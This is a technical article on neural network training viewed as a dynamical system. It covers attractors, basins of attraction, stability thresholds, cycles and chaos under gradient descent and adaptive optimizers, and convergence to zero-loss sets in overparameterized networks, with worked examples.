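# Attractors of neural network training: zero-loss sets, cycles and chaos as long-run outcomes of the optimizer

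## What does it mean for training to have an attractor?

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output. The output also depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that work well, using examples of inputs paired with the outputs they should produce. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct one. The training loss f(w) is the average loss over all the examples, so for a fixed set of examples it depends only on the weights w.

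Nobody can solve directly for the best weights of a network of any size, so training proceeds in steps. The gradient ∇f(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights the other way:

w_next = w − η∇f(w)

The step size η, or learning rate, sets how far the parameters move at each step. Full-batch training computes the gradient over every example at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Most practitioners instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the gradient of the loss on a small random subset of the examples, called a mini-batch, at each step. Many update rules, known generally as optimizers, also carry some memory from step to step, such as a running average of past gradients.

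If the step size η and the data stay fixed, full-batch training applies the same function at every step. For gradient descent on a loss f, this update map is φ(w) = w − η∇f(w), and after n steps from w₀ the weights are φⁿ(w₀). For an optimizer with memory, φ acts on the weights and the memory together. For SGD, each step applies a map picked at random from a set that has one map for each possible mini-batch. *Step Size Matters in Deep Learning*, an early treatment of training in these terms, pointed out that a run can converge to an orbit, meaning a repeating sequence of weights, instead of a fixed point, and that the step size determines which optima gradient descent can reach. An attractor is, loosely, a set of weights that many different starting points approach if the rule runs forever, though both "many" and "approach" need careful definition.

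### One weight and a parabola

Take a single weight w and the loss f(w) = λw²/2, a parabola with its minimum at 0. The slope at w is λw, and the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is λ everywhere. One step of gradient descent gives

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

so every step multiplies the weight by the same number, 1 − ηλ, and after n steps the weight is (1 − ηλ)ⁿ times its starting value. When η is below 1/λ the multiplier lies between 0 and 1 and the weight slides towards the minimum from one side. At η = 1/λ it arrives in a single step. Between 1/λ and 2/λ the multiplier is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the weight overshoots and lands on the other side, a little closer each time. At exactly 2/λ the multiplier is −1: the weight alternates between w₀ and −w₀ forever, and the loss never changes. Above 2/λ every overshoot is bigger than the last.

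With λ = 2 and an initial weight of 1, a step size of 0.9 gives the weights 1, −0.8, 0.64, −0.51 and so on towards zero. A step size of 1.1 gives 1, −1.2, 1.44 and so on, and after twenty steps the weight is about 38 and the loss has risen from 1 to about 1,470.

The divergence comes from the finite length of the steps. Gradient flow, which takes infinitely small steps, reaches the bottom of this parabola whatever λ is. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, traces the stability threshold in the neural-network literature back to this calculation, which numerical analysts know as the failure of Euler's method on a stiff equation. With many weights, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) replaces λ. Near a minimum, the loss looks like a separate parabola along each of the Hessian's eigenvectors, and the steepest parabola becomes unstable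 first. Its curvature, the largest eigenvalue, is called the sharpness, and the condition for stability is that the sharpness stay below 2/η.

On a parabola, the update map of gradient descent is linear, as Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues (2026) note in *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold*, so a run can oscillate forever within bounds only at the step size 2/λ. Even then, no cycle is an attractor, because a run that starts slightly off one cycle stays on a slightly different cycle. When the curvature varies from place to place, by contrast, a minimum that loses stability can be replaced by a cycle that attracts nearby runs.

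### Fixed points, basins and traps

A loss with two minima illustrates more of these terms. The loss f(w) = (w² − 1)²/4 has minima at 1 and −1, with a barrier of height 1/4 between them at w = 0. Its update map is φ(w) = w − η(w³ − w).

A fixed point is a state that the update map leaves unchanged. For plain gradient descent, the fixed points are exactly the points where the gradient is zero, so here they are 1, −1 and 0, the top of the barrier. An invariant set is any set that the map sends into itself, and a fixed point is the smallest kind. The limit set of a trajectory consists of the points that it keeps returning to, ever more closely, however long it runs. It is a single point for a run that converges and two points for a run that ends up alternating.

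The basin of attraction of a set is the collection of starting points whose limit sets lie inside that set. Hofmann (2026) worked out the basins for this loss exactly in *The Map Behind the Flow*. When η is below 1, every start with 0 < |w| < √(1 + 2/η) converges to one of the two minima, but not always to the nearer one. If w² exceeds 1 + 1/η, the first step carries the weight over the barrier. With η = 0.5, a run that starts at 1.9 jumps to about −0.58 and settles at −1, while one that starts at 2.3 diverges.

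A trapping region is a bounded region that trajectories enter and never leave. Under the strict definition, the region must be closed and one step must map it into its interior. With η = 0.1, the interval from −1.2 to 1.2 meets this definition, because one step maps it to the interval from about −1.147 to 1.147.

### Stability, trapping and volume

Mathematicians have used "attractor" for several different things, and the differences matter for training.

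A fixed point is Lyapunov stable if for every distance ρ > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that any run that starts within δ of the point stays within ρ of it at every later step. The run does not have to get any closer to the point. On the parabola at η = 2/λ, for example, every run stays at its initial distance from the minimum, so the minimum is Lyapunov stable even though no run that starts elsewhere reaches it.

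The lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) define a stronger notion, the attracting set. A set A is attracting if the map φ sends A onto itself, A is Lyapunov stable, and every point in some neighbourhood of A approaches A under repeated application of φ. For closed, bounded sets, this is equivalent to having a trapping neighbourhood, which is a trapping region T around A such that A is the intersection of T, φ(T), φ²(T) and so on. One application of φ is enough to check whether a proposed T is trapping. If φ changes slightly, T still traps, and the new attracting set cannot be much larger than the old one, though it can be much smaller.

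An attracting set can be much larger than the set of points where runs end up. In the two-minimum example with η = 0.1, the trapping region from −1.2 to 1.2 shrinks to the whole interval [−1, 1] under repeated updates, but every run that starts in the region, except at 0, converges to −1 or 1.

*On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) defines an attractor without requiring stability. A closed set is an attractor if its basin has positive volume (length for one weight, area for two, and so on) and no strictly smaller closed set has the same basin, up to a set of zero volume. The second condition excludes sets that contain unnecessary points. For example, the interval [−1, 1] fails it because the smaller set {−1, 1} attracts all the same starting points except 0.

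Some of Milnor's attractors are unstable. His simplest example is a map of the circle with a fixed point that attracts on one side and repels on the other. Gradient descent on the loss w³/3 behaves the same way near 0, with the update w − ηw². Every start between 0 and 1/η converges to 0, even though 0 isn't a minimum, while every negative start diverges to minus infinity, however close to 0 it is. Milnor also considers the map x² − c with c ≈ 1.4012. Nearly every start in a certain interval converges to one infinitely fine-grained set of points, but the exceptions lie arbitrarily close to every point of the interval. Under definitions that require an attractor to attract an entire neighbourhood, this map has no attractor.

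Milnor's definition is broad enough to admit some degenerate cases. For the parabola at exactly η = 2/λ, every interval [−a, a] counts as an attractor, since it is its own basin and has positive length, though nothing approaches it from outside. Under the same definition, any closed, bounded region of positive volume that the map sends into itself contains at least one attractor. Proving that an optimizer has a trapping region therefore also proves that it has an attractor, but doesn't show whether that attractor is a point, a cycle or something more complicated. The word "attractor" describes only where typical orbits go and doesn't imply any pull. *Attraction and Repulsion* recounts that a group of evolutionary biologists objected to the word because to them it suggested a supernatural agency steering evolution.

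Volume is the right measure for neural networks because training starts from random weights, often drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, which gives positive probability to exactly those sets that have positive volume. A run therefore has a positive probability of ending up at A precisely when A's basin has positive volume. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) states this for a single minimum, and the same argument applies to any set. Lyapunov stability gives the wrong answer in both of the odd cases above. A random start has probability zero of reaching the parabola's minimum at the threshold, even though that minimum is stable, and a positive probability of reaching the flat point of w³/3, which is unstable.

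Chemnitz and colleagues show that if a minimum has positive curvature in every direction and its sharpness is below 2/η, a set of nearby starts with positive volume stays near the minimum and converges to it. If the sharpness is above 2/η, no such set exists. At equality, the Hessian alone doesn't settle the matter. Runs might still land on an unstable minimum from far away, as they do under a map of Milnor's that equals 4x(1 − x²)² for |x| ≤ 1 and 0 elsewhere. This map pushes points near the origin away, but it sends every point outside [−1, 1] to the origin in one step. Chemnitz and colleagues rule this out for update maps that never send a set of positive volume onto a set of zero volume, a property that gradient descent has for generic networks. The criterion applies to isolated minima. A network with more weights than its data can determine typically has a continuum of minima, and a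 random start has zero probability of converging to any particular one chosen in advance.

### When the weights keep moving

Cycles and irregular motion have no single endpoint, but they can be described by how the gap between two nearby runs changes. One step multiplies a small gap by roughly φ′(w) = 1 − ηf″(w). The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of ln|φ′(w)| along the trajectory. Nearby runs merge exponentially if it is negative and separate exponentially if it is positive. For the parabola, the exponent is ln|1 − ηλ|, which is negative below the threshold, zero at it and positive above it. A positive exponent alone does not imply chaos, because training on the parabola diverges above the threshold. Chaos also requires that the runs stay bounded.

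With many weights, the matrix I − ηH replaces φ′, where H is the Hessian at the current weights. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, use this matrix to follow a small perturbation through training. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue α, one step multiplies the size of the perturbation by |1 − ηα|, so the perturbation grows where the curvature α is negative or greater than 2/η.

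At η = 2, training on the two-minimum loss is chaotic and can be solved exactly. The update map is 3w − 2w³, and Hofmann shows that the substitution w = √2·cos θ reduces it to tripling an angle, up to a change of sign. The weight always stays between −√2 and √2. A small difference between two angles triples at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 3, about 1.1, and no one could predict a run for long. Two runs whose angles start one ten-billionth of a radian apart are a third of a radian apart after twenty steps.

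An invariant measure describes the long-run averages of training. It is a probability distribution over weights that one update φ leaves unchanged, so if w is drawn from it, φ(w) has the same distribution. On a two-cycle it puts probability one half on each point. For the η = 2 example it is uniform in the angle, which makes the weight's probability density highest near ±√2 and lowest near 0. Under this distribution, the weight spends half its time with |w| below 1, the loss averages 1/8 (half the height of the barrier), and the root-mean-square gradient is about 0.71. The average loss is therefore steady even though the gradient never dies away.

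That combination is why Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, proposed invariant measures as the right notion of convergence for large networks. A classical theorem of Krylov and Bogolyubov guarantees that any continuous map of a closed, bounded set into itself has at least one invariant measure. If it has more than one, the averages depend on the starting point. For example, the two-minimum loss with a small step has one invariant measure concentrated at each minimum. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, suggest that for real networks the averages of the loss may agree even when the weights do not. They trained four copies of an image classifier from different starting points. The weights moved through different regions, but the test accuracies settled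 into the same distribution.

Random mini-batches require one more adjustment, because a run that gets a new random push at every step has no fixed set to settle on. For example, a model with one weight w might have two training examples, with losses (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2, and a mini-batch of one. The full loss has its minimum at 0, but each step replaces w by (1 − η)w + η or (1 − η)w − η, depending on which example is drawn, so the minimum isn't a fixed point. With η = 1/2, the invariant measure, which gives the long-run distribution of w, is uniform on [−1, 1]. With η = 2/3, it is concentrated on a Cantor set, which is what remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on.

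Tuci and colleagues use the pullback attractor for such systems. For a fixed sequence of random draws, it is the set of states the run can be in now, in the limit as its start moves further into the past. In the two-example case, each step multiplies the influence of the starting point by 1 − η, so the pullback attractor is a single moving point determined by the draws. Two runs with the same draws therefore converge to each other but keep moving.

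### The descent inequality

One classical inequality excludes cycles and chaos when the steps are short enough. Suppose the gradient is L-Lipschitz, which means that the gradients at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. (For a smooth loss, this caps the curvature at L in size.) Write g for the gradient at w, so that the next weights are w − ηg. Moving along the straight line from one to the other, the loss changes by

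f(w − ηg) − f(w) = −η ∫₀¹ g · ∇f(w − sηg) ds

At the fraction s of the way along, the gradient differs from g by at most Lsη‖g‖. Replacing it by g therefore introduces an error of at most η‖g‖ · Lη‖g‖ · ∫₀¹ s ds = Lη²‖g‖²/2, and so

f(w − ηg) − f(w) ≤ −η(1 − Lη/2)‖g‖²

If η is below 2/L, the factor in brackets is positive, and every step from a point with nonzero gradient lowers the loss. This rules out cycles, because a cycle must return to its starting loss. The loss cannot fall below zero, so adding the inequality up over all steps shows that the squared gradients have a finite sum, and hence that the gradient tends to zero. Every invariant measure must then be concentrated on points where the gradient is zero, which rules out chaos. The weights can still drift to infinity along a slope that keeps getting gentler.

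*Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) derives a diagnostic from the inequality by dividing the change in loss over one step by η‖g‖². In the stable regime, this ratio stays below a fixed negative number. For the parabola, it equals −1 + ηλ/2, which is close to −1 for tiny steps and rises to 0 at the threshold.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. No single L bounds the curvature of the two-minimum loss, which grows without limit away from the centre. Hofmann still showed that for step sizes up to 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.828, the loss falls at every step from every start in the basin. For step sizes between 0.828 and 1, descent from all those starts still converges to a minimum, but the loss can rise along the way.

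Cycles and chaos in training can therefore arise only when one of the proof's assumptions fails, and the most obvious candidate is the limit on step size. Zhang and colleagues ran gradient descent on 100·sin θ₁·sin θ₂, for which L is 100 and the guarantee ends at η = 0.02. With η = 0.01, the run converged quickly to a point of zero gradient. With η = 0.04, it ended up moving among a few points in a regular pattern, so the time-averaged loss settled but the loss at each step did not.

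The proof also assumes that the update is exactly −η times the current gradient. The optimizer RMSProp breaks this assumption because it divides each component of the gradient by a running measure of that component's recent size. Loh and colleagues showed that, even on quadratic losses, the minimum is unstable under RMSProp when the step size exceeds 2ε/λ_max, where λ_max is the sharpness and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every trajectory still enters a trapping region, where they proved that two-cycles exist and found chaotic motion numerically. Gradient descent is linear on the same losses, so the cycles and chaos come from the optimizer alone.

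Normalizing the updates can also keep training from coming to rest. For Muon, an optimizer that normalizes its updates, *Last-Iterate Stationarity of Muon with Finitely Many Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2026) proves that without a stabilizing constant, a two-cycle can persist at any positive constant step size. In one dimension with the minimum at 0, if every step has length η regardless of the gradient's size, a weight at η/2 jumps to −η/2 and then back again. Sampling noise can have the same effect. The two-example loss above has L = 2/2 = 1, so a step size of 1/2 is well within the guarantee for full-batch training, but mini-batch training at that step size never comes to rest.

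### Runs that stop

An attractor describes what happens after infinitely many steps, and real runs stop. Slow directions make this more than a technicality. With η = 0.1, a parabola of curvature 5 shrinks its displacement a millionfold in twenty steps, whereas a parabola of curvature 0.001 still has 37% of its displacement left after ten thousand. Milnor's definition takes no account of the difference, since a basin of positive volume can take any length of time to drain. (Taken literally, infinity has an odd consequence on a computer. Finite precision allows only finitely many states, so every deterministic run with a fixed update map must eventually repeat itself exactly, though usually after far more steps than anyone will take.)

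The evidence is mixed on whether training runs of large networks get near any long-run regime before they end. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the gradient hardly shrank when training the language model GPT-2, and grew when training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although the optimizers were still making consistent progress. That looks like a transient. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet at a constant step size of 0.01 for 300 epochs (passes through the data) and saw no clear progress after about 50, while the gradient stayed well away from zero. That looks more like a statistical steady state, but the loss curve could also look flat if the run were still drifting very slowly.

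The update map also usually changes during training. Practitioners lower the step size on a schedule, the optimizer rescales its steps as its memory fills, and the mix of data may shift. Farid points out that training is then a non-autonomous system, one whose rule depends on time, and theorems about a fixed map don't carry over automatically. A schedule can even make the weights converge to a point that isn't an attractor. On a parabola with λ = 1, if the step size starts at 0.1 and halves at every step, the weight converges to about 81% of its starting value, which is not an attractor under any fixed step size in the sequence. Chandramoorthy and colleagues avoid rapidly vanishing step sizes for this reason. One can still study the attractors of the map at a given moment, and these are relevant to the actual run wherever the weights settle faster than the map changes. That often holds in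 the sharp directions of the loss and fails in the flat ones, so a single run can be close to its attractor in some directions and far from it in others.

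## When does the zero-loss set attract gradient descent?

A network with enough weights can often fit its training data exactly, usually in infinitely many ways. Suppose a linear model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and target 2. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 then has zero loss. No single point on the line is an attractor in Milnor's sense, but the whole line can be, depending on how steeply the loss rises on either side of it relative to the step size.

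### The shape of the set

Suppose a network with D weights and q outputs trains on N examples. Fitting the data exactly means solving qN equations, one for each output on each example, in D unknowns. Each equation usually removes one dimension from the space of solutions, so if D is greater than qN, we expect the solutions to form a set of dimension D − qN. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves that, for any such architecture with smooth activation functions (the nonlinear functions applied between layers) and almost every choice of targets, the zero-loss set is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension D − qN.

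The proof collects the errors on all the examples into one vector r(w) with qN entries, so the zero-loss set is where r(w) = 0. By Sard's theorem, for almost every vector c, the matrix of derivatives of r has full rank wherever r(w) = c. The solutions of r(w) = c then form a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of parameters minus qN. If 0 is one of the exceptional vectors, an arbitrarily small shift of the targets makes this hold for the zero-loss set.

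Even a simple network can have a zero-loss set that isn't smooth. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and is trained on the single input 1. If the target is 0, the squared error is u²v², and the zero-loss set consists of the axes u = 0 and v = 0. This set isn't smooth at the origin, where the axes cross. The derivatives of uv with respect to u and v are v and u, which are both zero there. For any other target, however close to 0, the zero-loss set is a hyperbola with two smooth branches. A target drawn from a continuous distribution equals 0 with probability zero, but people often choose 0 as a target, for instance to mark the wrong classes in classification. For such data, it is reasonable to expect a smooth zero-loss set, but it isn't guaranteed.

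Counting equations also doesn't show that a solution exists. Cooper constructed one for networks whose last hidden layer has at least N units and whose activation function is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, sorts them, and puts the threshold of the jth unit between the projections of examples j − 1 and j. That unit then outputs zero on the first j − 1 examples, so the output weights only need to solve a triangular system of equations, which always has a solution. Practical networks are usually much narrower. Cooper's later paper, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), conjectures that zero-loss solutions appear long before the last layer reaches N units, but doesn't prove it. The largest models may have no exact solutions. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization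 in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, point out that models with billions or trillions of weights train on datasets that impose a comparable number of equations.

When the zero-loss set exists, it is usually curved, so the standard theory of convex optimization doesn't apply. The minimizers of a convex function on a ball form a convex set, which contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A curved surface doesn't contain all such segments, so the loss isn't convex on any ball around a point of the set, however small.

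### Short steps converge at a linear rate

Liu and colleagues replace convexity with a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. For a loss whose lowest possible value is zero, it requires a constant μ > 0 such that

½‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ μf(w)

at every point of some region. The gradient can then vanish only where the loss is zero, so the region contains no saddle points and no local minima with positive loss.

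For the squared-error loss f = ‖r‖²/2, let J be the matrix of derivatives of r, with a row for each equation and a column for each weight. The gradient is Jᵀr, so ½‖∇f‖² = ½rᵀJJᵀr, which is at least f times the smallest eigenvalue of K = JJᵀ, a matrix called the tangent kernel. The inequality therefore holds with constant μ wherever every eigenvalue of K is at least μ. (Averaging the loss over the examples would only divide f and μ by N.) For the two weights in series, K is the number u² + v², so the inequality fails only near the origin. In general, Liu and colleagues argue by counting equations that the points where K has a zero eigenvalue should form a set of dimension only qN − 1.

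Now suppose that the gradient is also L-Lipschitz on the region and that η is at most 1/L. By the descent inequality, a step from a point with gradient g lowers the loss by at least η‖g‖²/2, and the PL inequality turns this into

f(w_next) ≤ (1 − ημ)f(w)

The loss shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, which is what "convergence at a linear rate" means. The length of the path is finite too. The square root of the loss falls at each step by at least

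(f(w) − f(w_next)) / (2√f(w)) ≥ η‖g‖² / (4√f(w)) ≥ η‖g‖·√(μ/8)

where the last inequality uses ‖g‖ ≥ √(2μf(w)). Since η‖g‖ is the length of the step, the whole path from w₀ can't be longer than √(8f(w₀)/μ). A path of finite length ends at a single point, and here that point has zero loss.

Because gradient descent can travel only a limited distance from w₀, the inequality only has to hold near w₀. If it and the bound on L hold throughout a ball around w₀ with a radius slightly larger than that distance, the ball must contain a zero-loss point and gradient descent must reach one. Polyak proved a result of this kind in 1963, and *First order online optimisation using forward gradients in over-parameterised systems* (2022) restates it with a ball whose radius grows like 1/μ instead of 1/√μ. The smaller radius can't be made much smaller. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) notes that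 for any μ, some losses have no zero-loss point closer to w₀ than √(2f(w₀)/μ), which is half the bound above.

Suppose the two weights in series have target 1, so that f = (uv − 1)²/2, and training starts at u = 1.5, v = 0.5, where the loss is 0.031. Within half a unit of the start, u² + v² stays above 1.16 and the curvature stays below 5. The path is therefore at most √(8 × 0.03125/1.16) ≈ 0.46 long, and every run from this start with a step size up to 0.2 converges to a point on the curve uv = 1. With η = 0.2, the weights end about 0.15 from where they started.

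The hard part for real networks is showing that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays well above zero along the whole path. Liu and colleagues prove this for very wide networks. If every hidden layer has at least m units and the output layer is linear, moving a fixed distance from a random start changes that eigenvalue by an amount of order 1/√m, so if K is well conditioned at the start, it stays so. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) observes that most proofs of linear rates for networks rely on assumptions as strong as this one, such as infinite width, infinitely small steps or a special initialization.

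The inequality can fail for narrower networks. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proved that, for shallow networks of ReLU units, whose activation function is max(0, x), mild overparameterization leaves the inequality failing arbitrarily close to every global minimum where the loss is differentiable. A positive μ at each point isn't enough either. *Global convergence of ResNets* (2021) notes that if μ can shrink as the weights grow, the loss may converge slowly or stall at a positive value when the weights never settle. A one-weight model with output e⁻ʷ and target −1 stalls in this way. Its loss (e⁻ʷ + 1)²/2 satisfies the inequality at every w with μ = e⁻²ʷ, but the weight goes to infinity and the loss never gets below 1/2.

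### Longer steps exclude the steep parts

The bound η ≤ 1/L uses the worst curvature anywhere in the region. What matters for convergence to a particular zero-loss point, however, is the curvature at that point. The Hessian of the squared-error loss is

H = JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ∇²rᵢ

and on the zero-loss set every error rᵢ is zero, so only JᵀJ remains. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of K. If J has full rank, the Hessian therefore has qN positive eigenvalues and D − qN zero ones, as Cooper showed. The smallest eigenvalue of K limits how slowly the loss can fall, and the largest is the sharpness. Cooper compares this pattern with earlier measurements on trained networks, which found many eigenvalues near zero, some positive ones and a few small negative ones. A Hessian of the form JᵀJ has no negative eigenvalues, so the negative ones must have come from the second term, and hence from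 networks that hadn't quite reached zero loss.

The zero eigenvalues belong to the directions tangent to the set, and the positive ones to the directions perpendicular to it. A small tangent displacement persists because it leads to another zero-loss point, which is also fixed. Perpendicular displacements behave as they do near an isolated minimum, so they all shrink if the sharpness is below 2/η, which is the condition for transverse stability.

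A theorem about this needs a definition of what it means for a single point in a continuum of zero-loss points to attract runs. In *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, Chemnitz and Engel (2025) study the distribution of the point to which a run from a random start converges. A zero-loss point is in the support of this distribution if every neighbourhood of it within the zero-loss set has a positive probability of containing the limit. Chemnitz and colleagues restate this as a definition of stability, in which a zero-loss point is stable if, for every such neighbourhood V, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a point in V have positive volume.

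Chemnitz and Engel prove, under three hypotheses, that a zero-loss point is in the support if its sharpness is below 2/η and isn't if its sharpness is above 2/η. The first hypothesis is that J has full rank at every zero-loss point, meaning the gradients of the network's outputs on the different examples are linearly independent. The other two carry over from the result for isolated minima. The random start must give positive probability to exactly the sets of positive volume, and the update map must be non-singular, meaning it never sends a set of positive volume onto one of zero volume.

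For points below the threshold, the proof uses coordinates in which the zero-loss set is flat. Close to the chosen point, each step multiplies the distance from the set by at most some γ < 1. It also moves the weights along the set, but by no more than a small multiple δ of that distance. If a run starts at distance d from the set, its sideways moves add up to at most

δd(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δd/(1 − γ)

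so it converges to a zero-loss point close to the chosen one. Above the threshold, the starts that stay close to the point forever lie on a surface with fewer than D dimensions, which has zero volume. Because the map is non-singular, the set of all earlier points that eventually land on that surface has zero volume too.

Exceptional runs can still converge to a steep point, for example by starting exactly there and never moving. The theorem also doesn't cover points whose sharpness is exactly 2/η. However, the support is a closed set, so it includes any such point that has stable points arbitrarily close to it. Chemnitz and Engel state the result for networks with one output and extend it to several by treating each output as a separate example. The result doesn't apply to classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, because finite weights never bring that loss to zero, so the zero-loss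 set is empty.

### The two-weight network with target 1

For f = (uv − 1)²/2, the zero-loss set is the hyperbola uv = 1, with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The derivatives of uv are never both zero on this set, so the full-rank condition holds. The update map is a polynomial whose matrix of derivatives is invertible almost everywhere, so it is non-singular.

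The sharpness at a point of the curve is u² + v². It is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it equals 2, and it grows without limit along the arms. With η = 0.5 the threshold 2/η is 4. Since v = 1/u on the curve, the condition is u² + 1/u² < 4, or

2 − √3 < u² < 2 + √3

On the positive branch, u must therefore lie between about 0.518 and 1.932. Other step sizes give other arcs.

| Step size η | Threshold 2/η | Stable values of u on the positive branch |
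|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.224 to 4.467 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.356 to 2.806 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.518 to 1.932 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.707 to 1.414 |
| 1 | 2 | no arc; u = 1 is borderline |
| above 1 | below 2 | none |

(Chemnitz and colleagues draw the curve at η = 0.5 with stable and unstable stretches, but print the loss without the factor 1/2. As printed, the loss would have twice the sharpness everywhere, and no stable arc would be left at that step size.)

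Two runs with η = 0.5 show the difference. From (1.5, 0.5), the error uv − 1 goes −0.25, 0.074, −0.032, 0.013, and the weights settle at about (1.544, 0.648). The sharpness there is about 2.80, so near the end each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5 × 2.80 = −0.40. From (2.5, 0.41), which is closer to the curve, the error goes 0.025, −0.055, 0.121, −0.267, more than doubling in size each time. The run leaves that part of the curve, though it can still settle on a flatter part later.

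The quantity u² − v² measures how unequal the weights are, and so where along the curve a run is. Writing r for the error uv − 1, one step changes it to

(u² − v²)(1 − η²r²)

The change in u² − v² at each step scales with the square of the error, so it is very small when the error is small. In the run from (1.5, 0.5), u² − v² falls only from 2 to about 1.97. Under gradient flow it doesn't change, so the starting point alone determines the end point.

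The closed arc from 0.518 to 1.932 is an attractor in Milnor's sense, because its basin has positive volume and removing any stretch of the arc would shrink the basin by a positive volume. Every shorter closed piece of positive length is also an attractor for the same reason. A single point isn't, because the starting points that lead to it form only a curve.

The basin doesn't cover the whole plane. From (5, 5) with η = 0.5, the first step lands on (−55, −55) and the run diverges. The curvature of this loss grows without limit, so no single L bounds it everywhere. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) note that this is also true of squared loss for every deep linear network, which only multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices. Convergence proofs for these networks must first show that the weights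 stay bounded.

### Does a run settle on one point?

The loss and the gradient could both tend to zero while the weights keep moving along the zero-loss set forever. The steps would get shorter, but too slowly for their total length to be finite. The descent inequality doesn't rule this out, because it only bounds the sum of the squared step lengths.

Łojasiewicz's theorem, from the early 1980s, does rule it out for gradient flow on an analytic loss, which is one that agrees with its Taylor series near every point. Its central ingredient is an inequality that holds near every point w* of such a function:

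‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ c|f(w) − f(w*)|ᵖ

for some c > 0 and some exponent p with 0 ≤ p < 1. The PL inequality is the case p = 1/2 with f(w*) = 0. The argument for finite length works for any p below 1, with the power 1 − p of the loss taking the place of the square root. A gradient-flow run on an analytic loss therefore either goes off to infinity or converges to a single point.

Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, extended this to algorithms that take discrete steps. They require that every step that moves the weights changes the loss, and that the loss falls by at least a fixed multiple σ of the gradient's length times the step's length. For gradient descent with η below 2/L, the descent inequality gives both conditions, with σ = 1 − Lη/2. *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026) uses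 the same check to prove convergence to a single point in a model of associative memory. Networks with analytic activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, have an analytic squared-error loss. ReLU networks don't, and neither do networks that use Cooper's example of a smooth activation function, which equals x·exp(−1/x) for positive x and 0 otherwise.

Having derivatives of every order isn't enough. Curry described the reason in 1944: a gully that spirals around a circle infinitely many times. Absil and colleagues wrote down an explicit loss of this kind, in polar coordinates (ρ, θ):

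f = e^(−1/(1−ρ²)) · [1 − a(ρ)·sin(θ − 1/(1−ρ²))] for ρ < 1, and f = 0 for ρ ≥ 1

where a(ρ) = 4ρ⁴/(4ρ⁴ + (1−ρ²)⁴). A gradient-flow run that starts on the spiral θ = 1/(1 − ρ²) stays on it. It winds outwards towards the unit circle forever, and its limit set is the whole circle.

On the spiral the loss is e^(−θ), and close to the circle the gradient's length almost equals the loss. That corresponds to an exponent of 1 in Łojasiewicz's inequality, just outside the permitted range. The path's length behaves like the integral of df/f, which diverges only logarithmically. Each turn divides the loss by e^(2π), about 535, and takes about 535 times as long as the turn before. A run lasting a million units of time would therefore make only about two turns and would appear to have converged.

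Even a gradient-flow path that converges can circle its limit infinitely often. Gruen (2024), in *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture*, built a smooth loss on which a path of finite length does this. It can't happen on analytic losses, where the direction from the limit to the current point always converges, as René Thom conjectured in 1989 and others later proved.

If J has full rank at a point in a network's zero-loss set, the smallest eigenvalue of K is positive there and nearby. The PL inequality therefore holds near that point, even if the loss is not analytic, and rules out endless sliding. The spiral example does not satisfy the inequality, because every derivative of its loss vanishes on the circle.

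Analyticity also matters for stability. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, proved that the Lyapunov stable points of gradient flow are exactly the local minima if the loss is analytic, but that neither property implies the other if the loss is only smooth. Every point of the hyperbola uv = 1 is therefore stable under gradient flow, however sharply the loss curves there. The arms of the hyperbola are unstable under gradient descent only because its step size is finite.

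### Weight decay turns the set into a slow path

Practitioners often use weight decay, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, pulling every weight towards zero. At a zero-loss point the penalty has gradient 2λw, so the point is no longer fixed unless w is zero, and even a very small λ changes where a run ends up.

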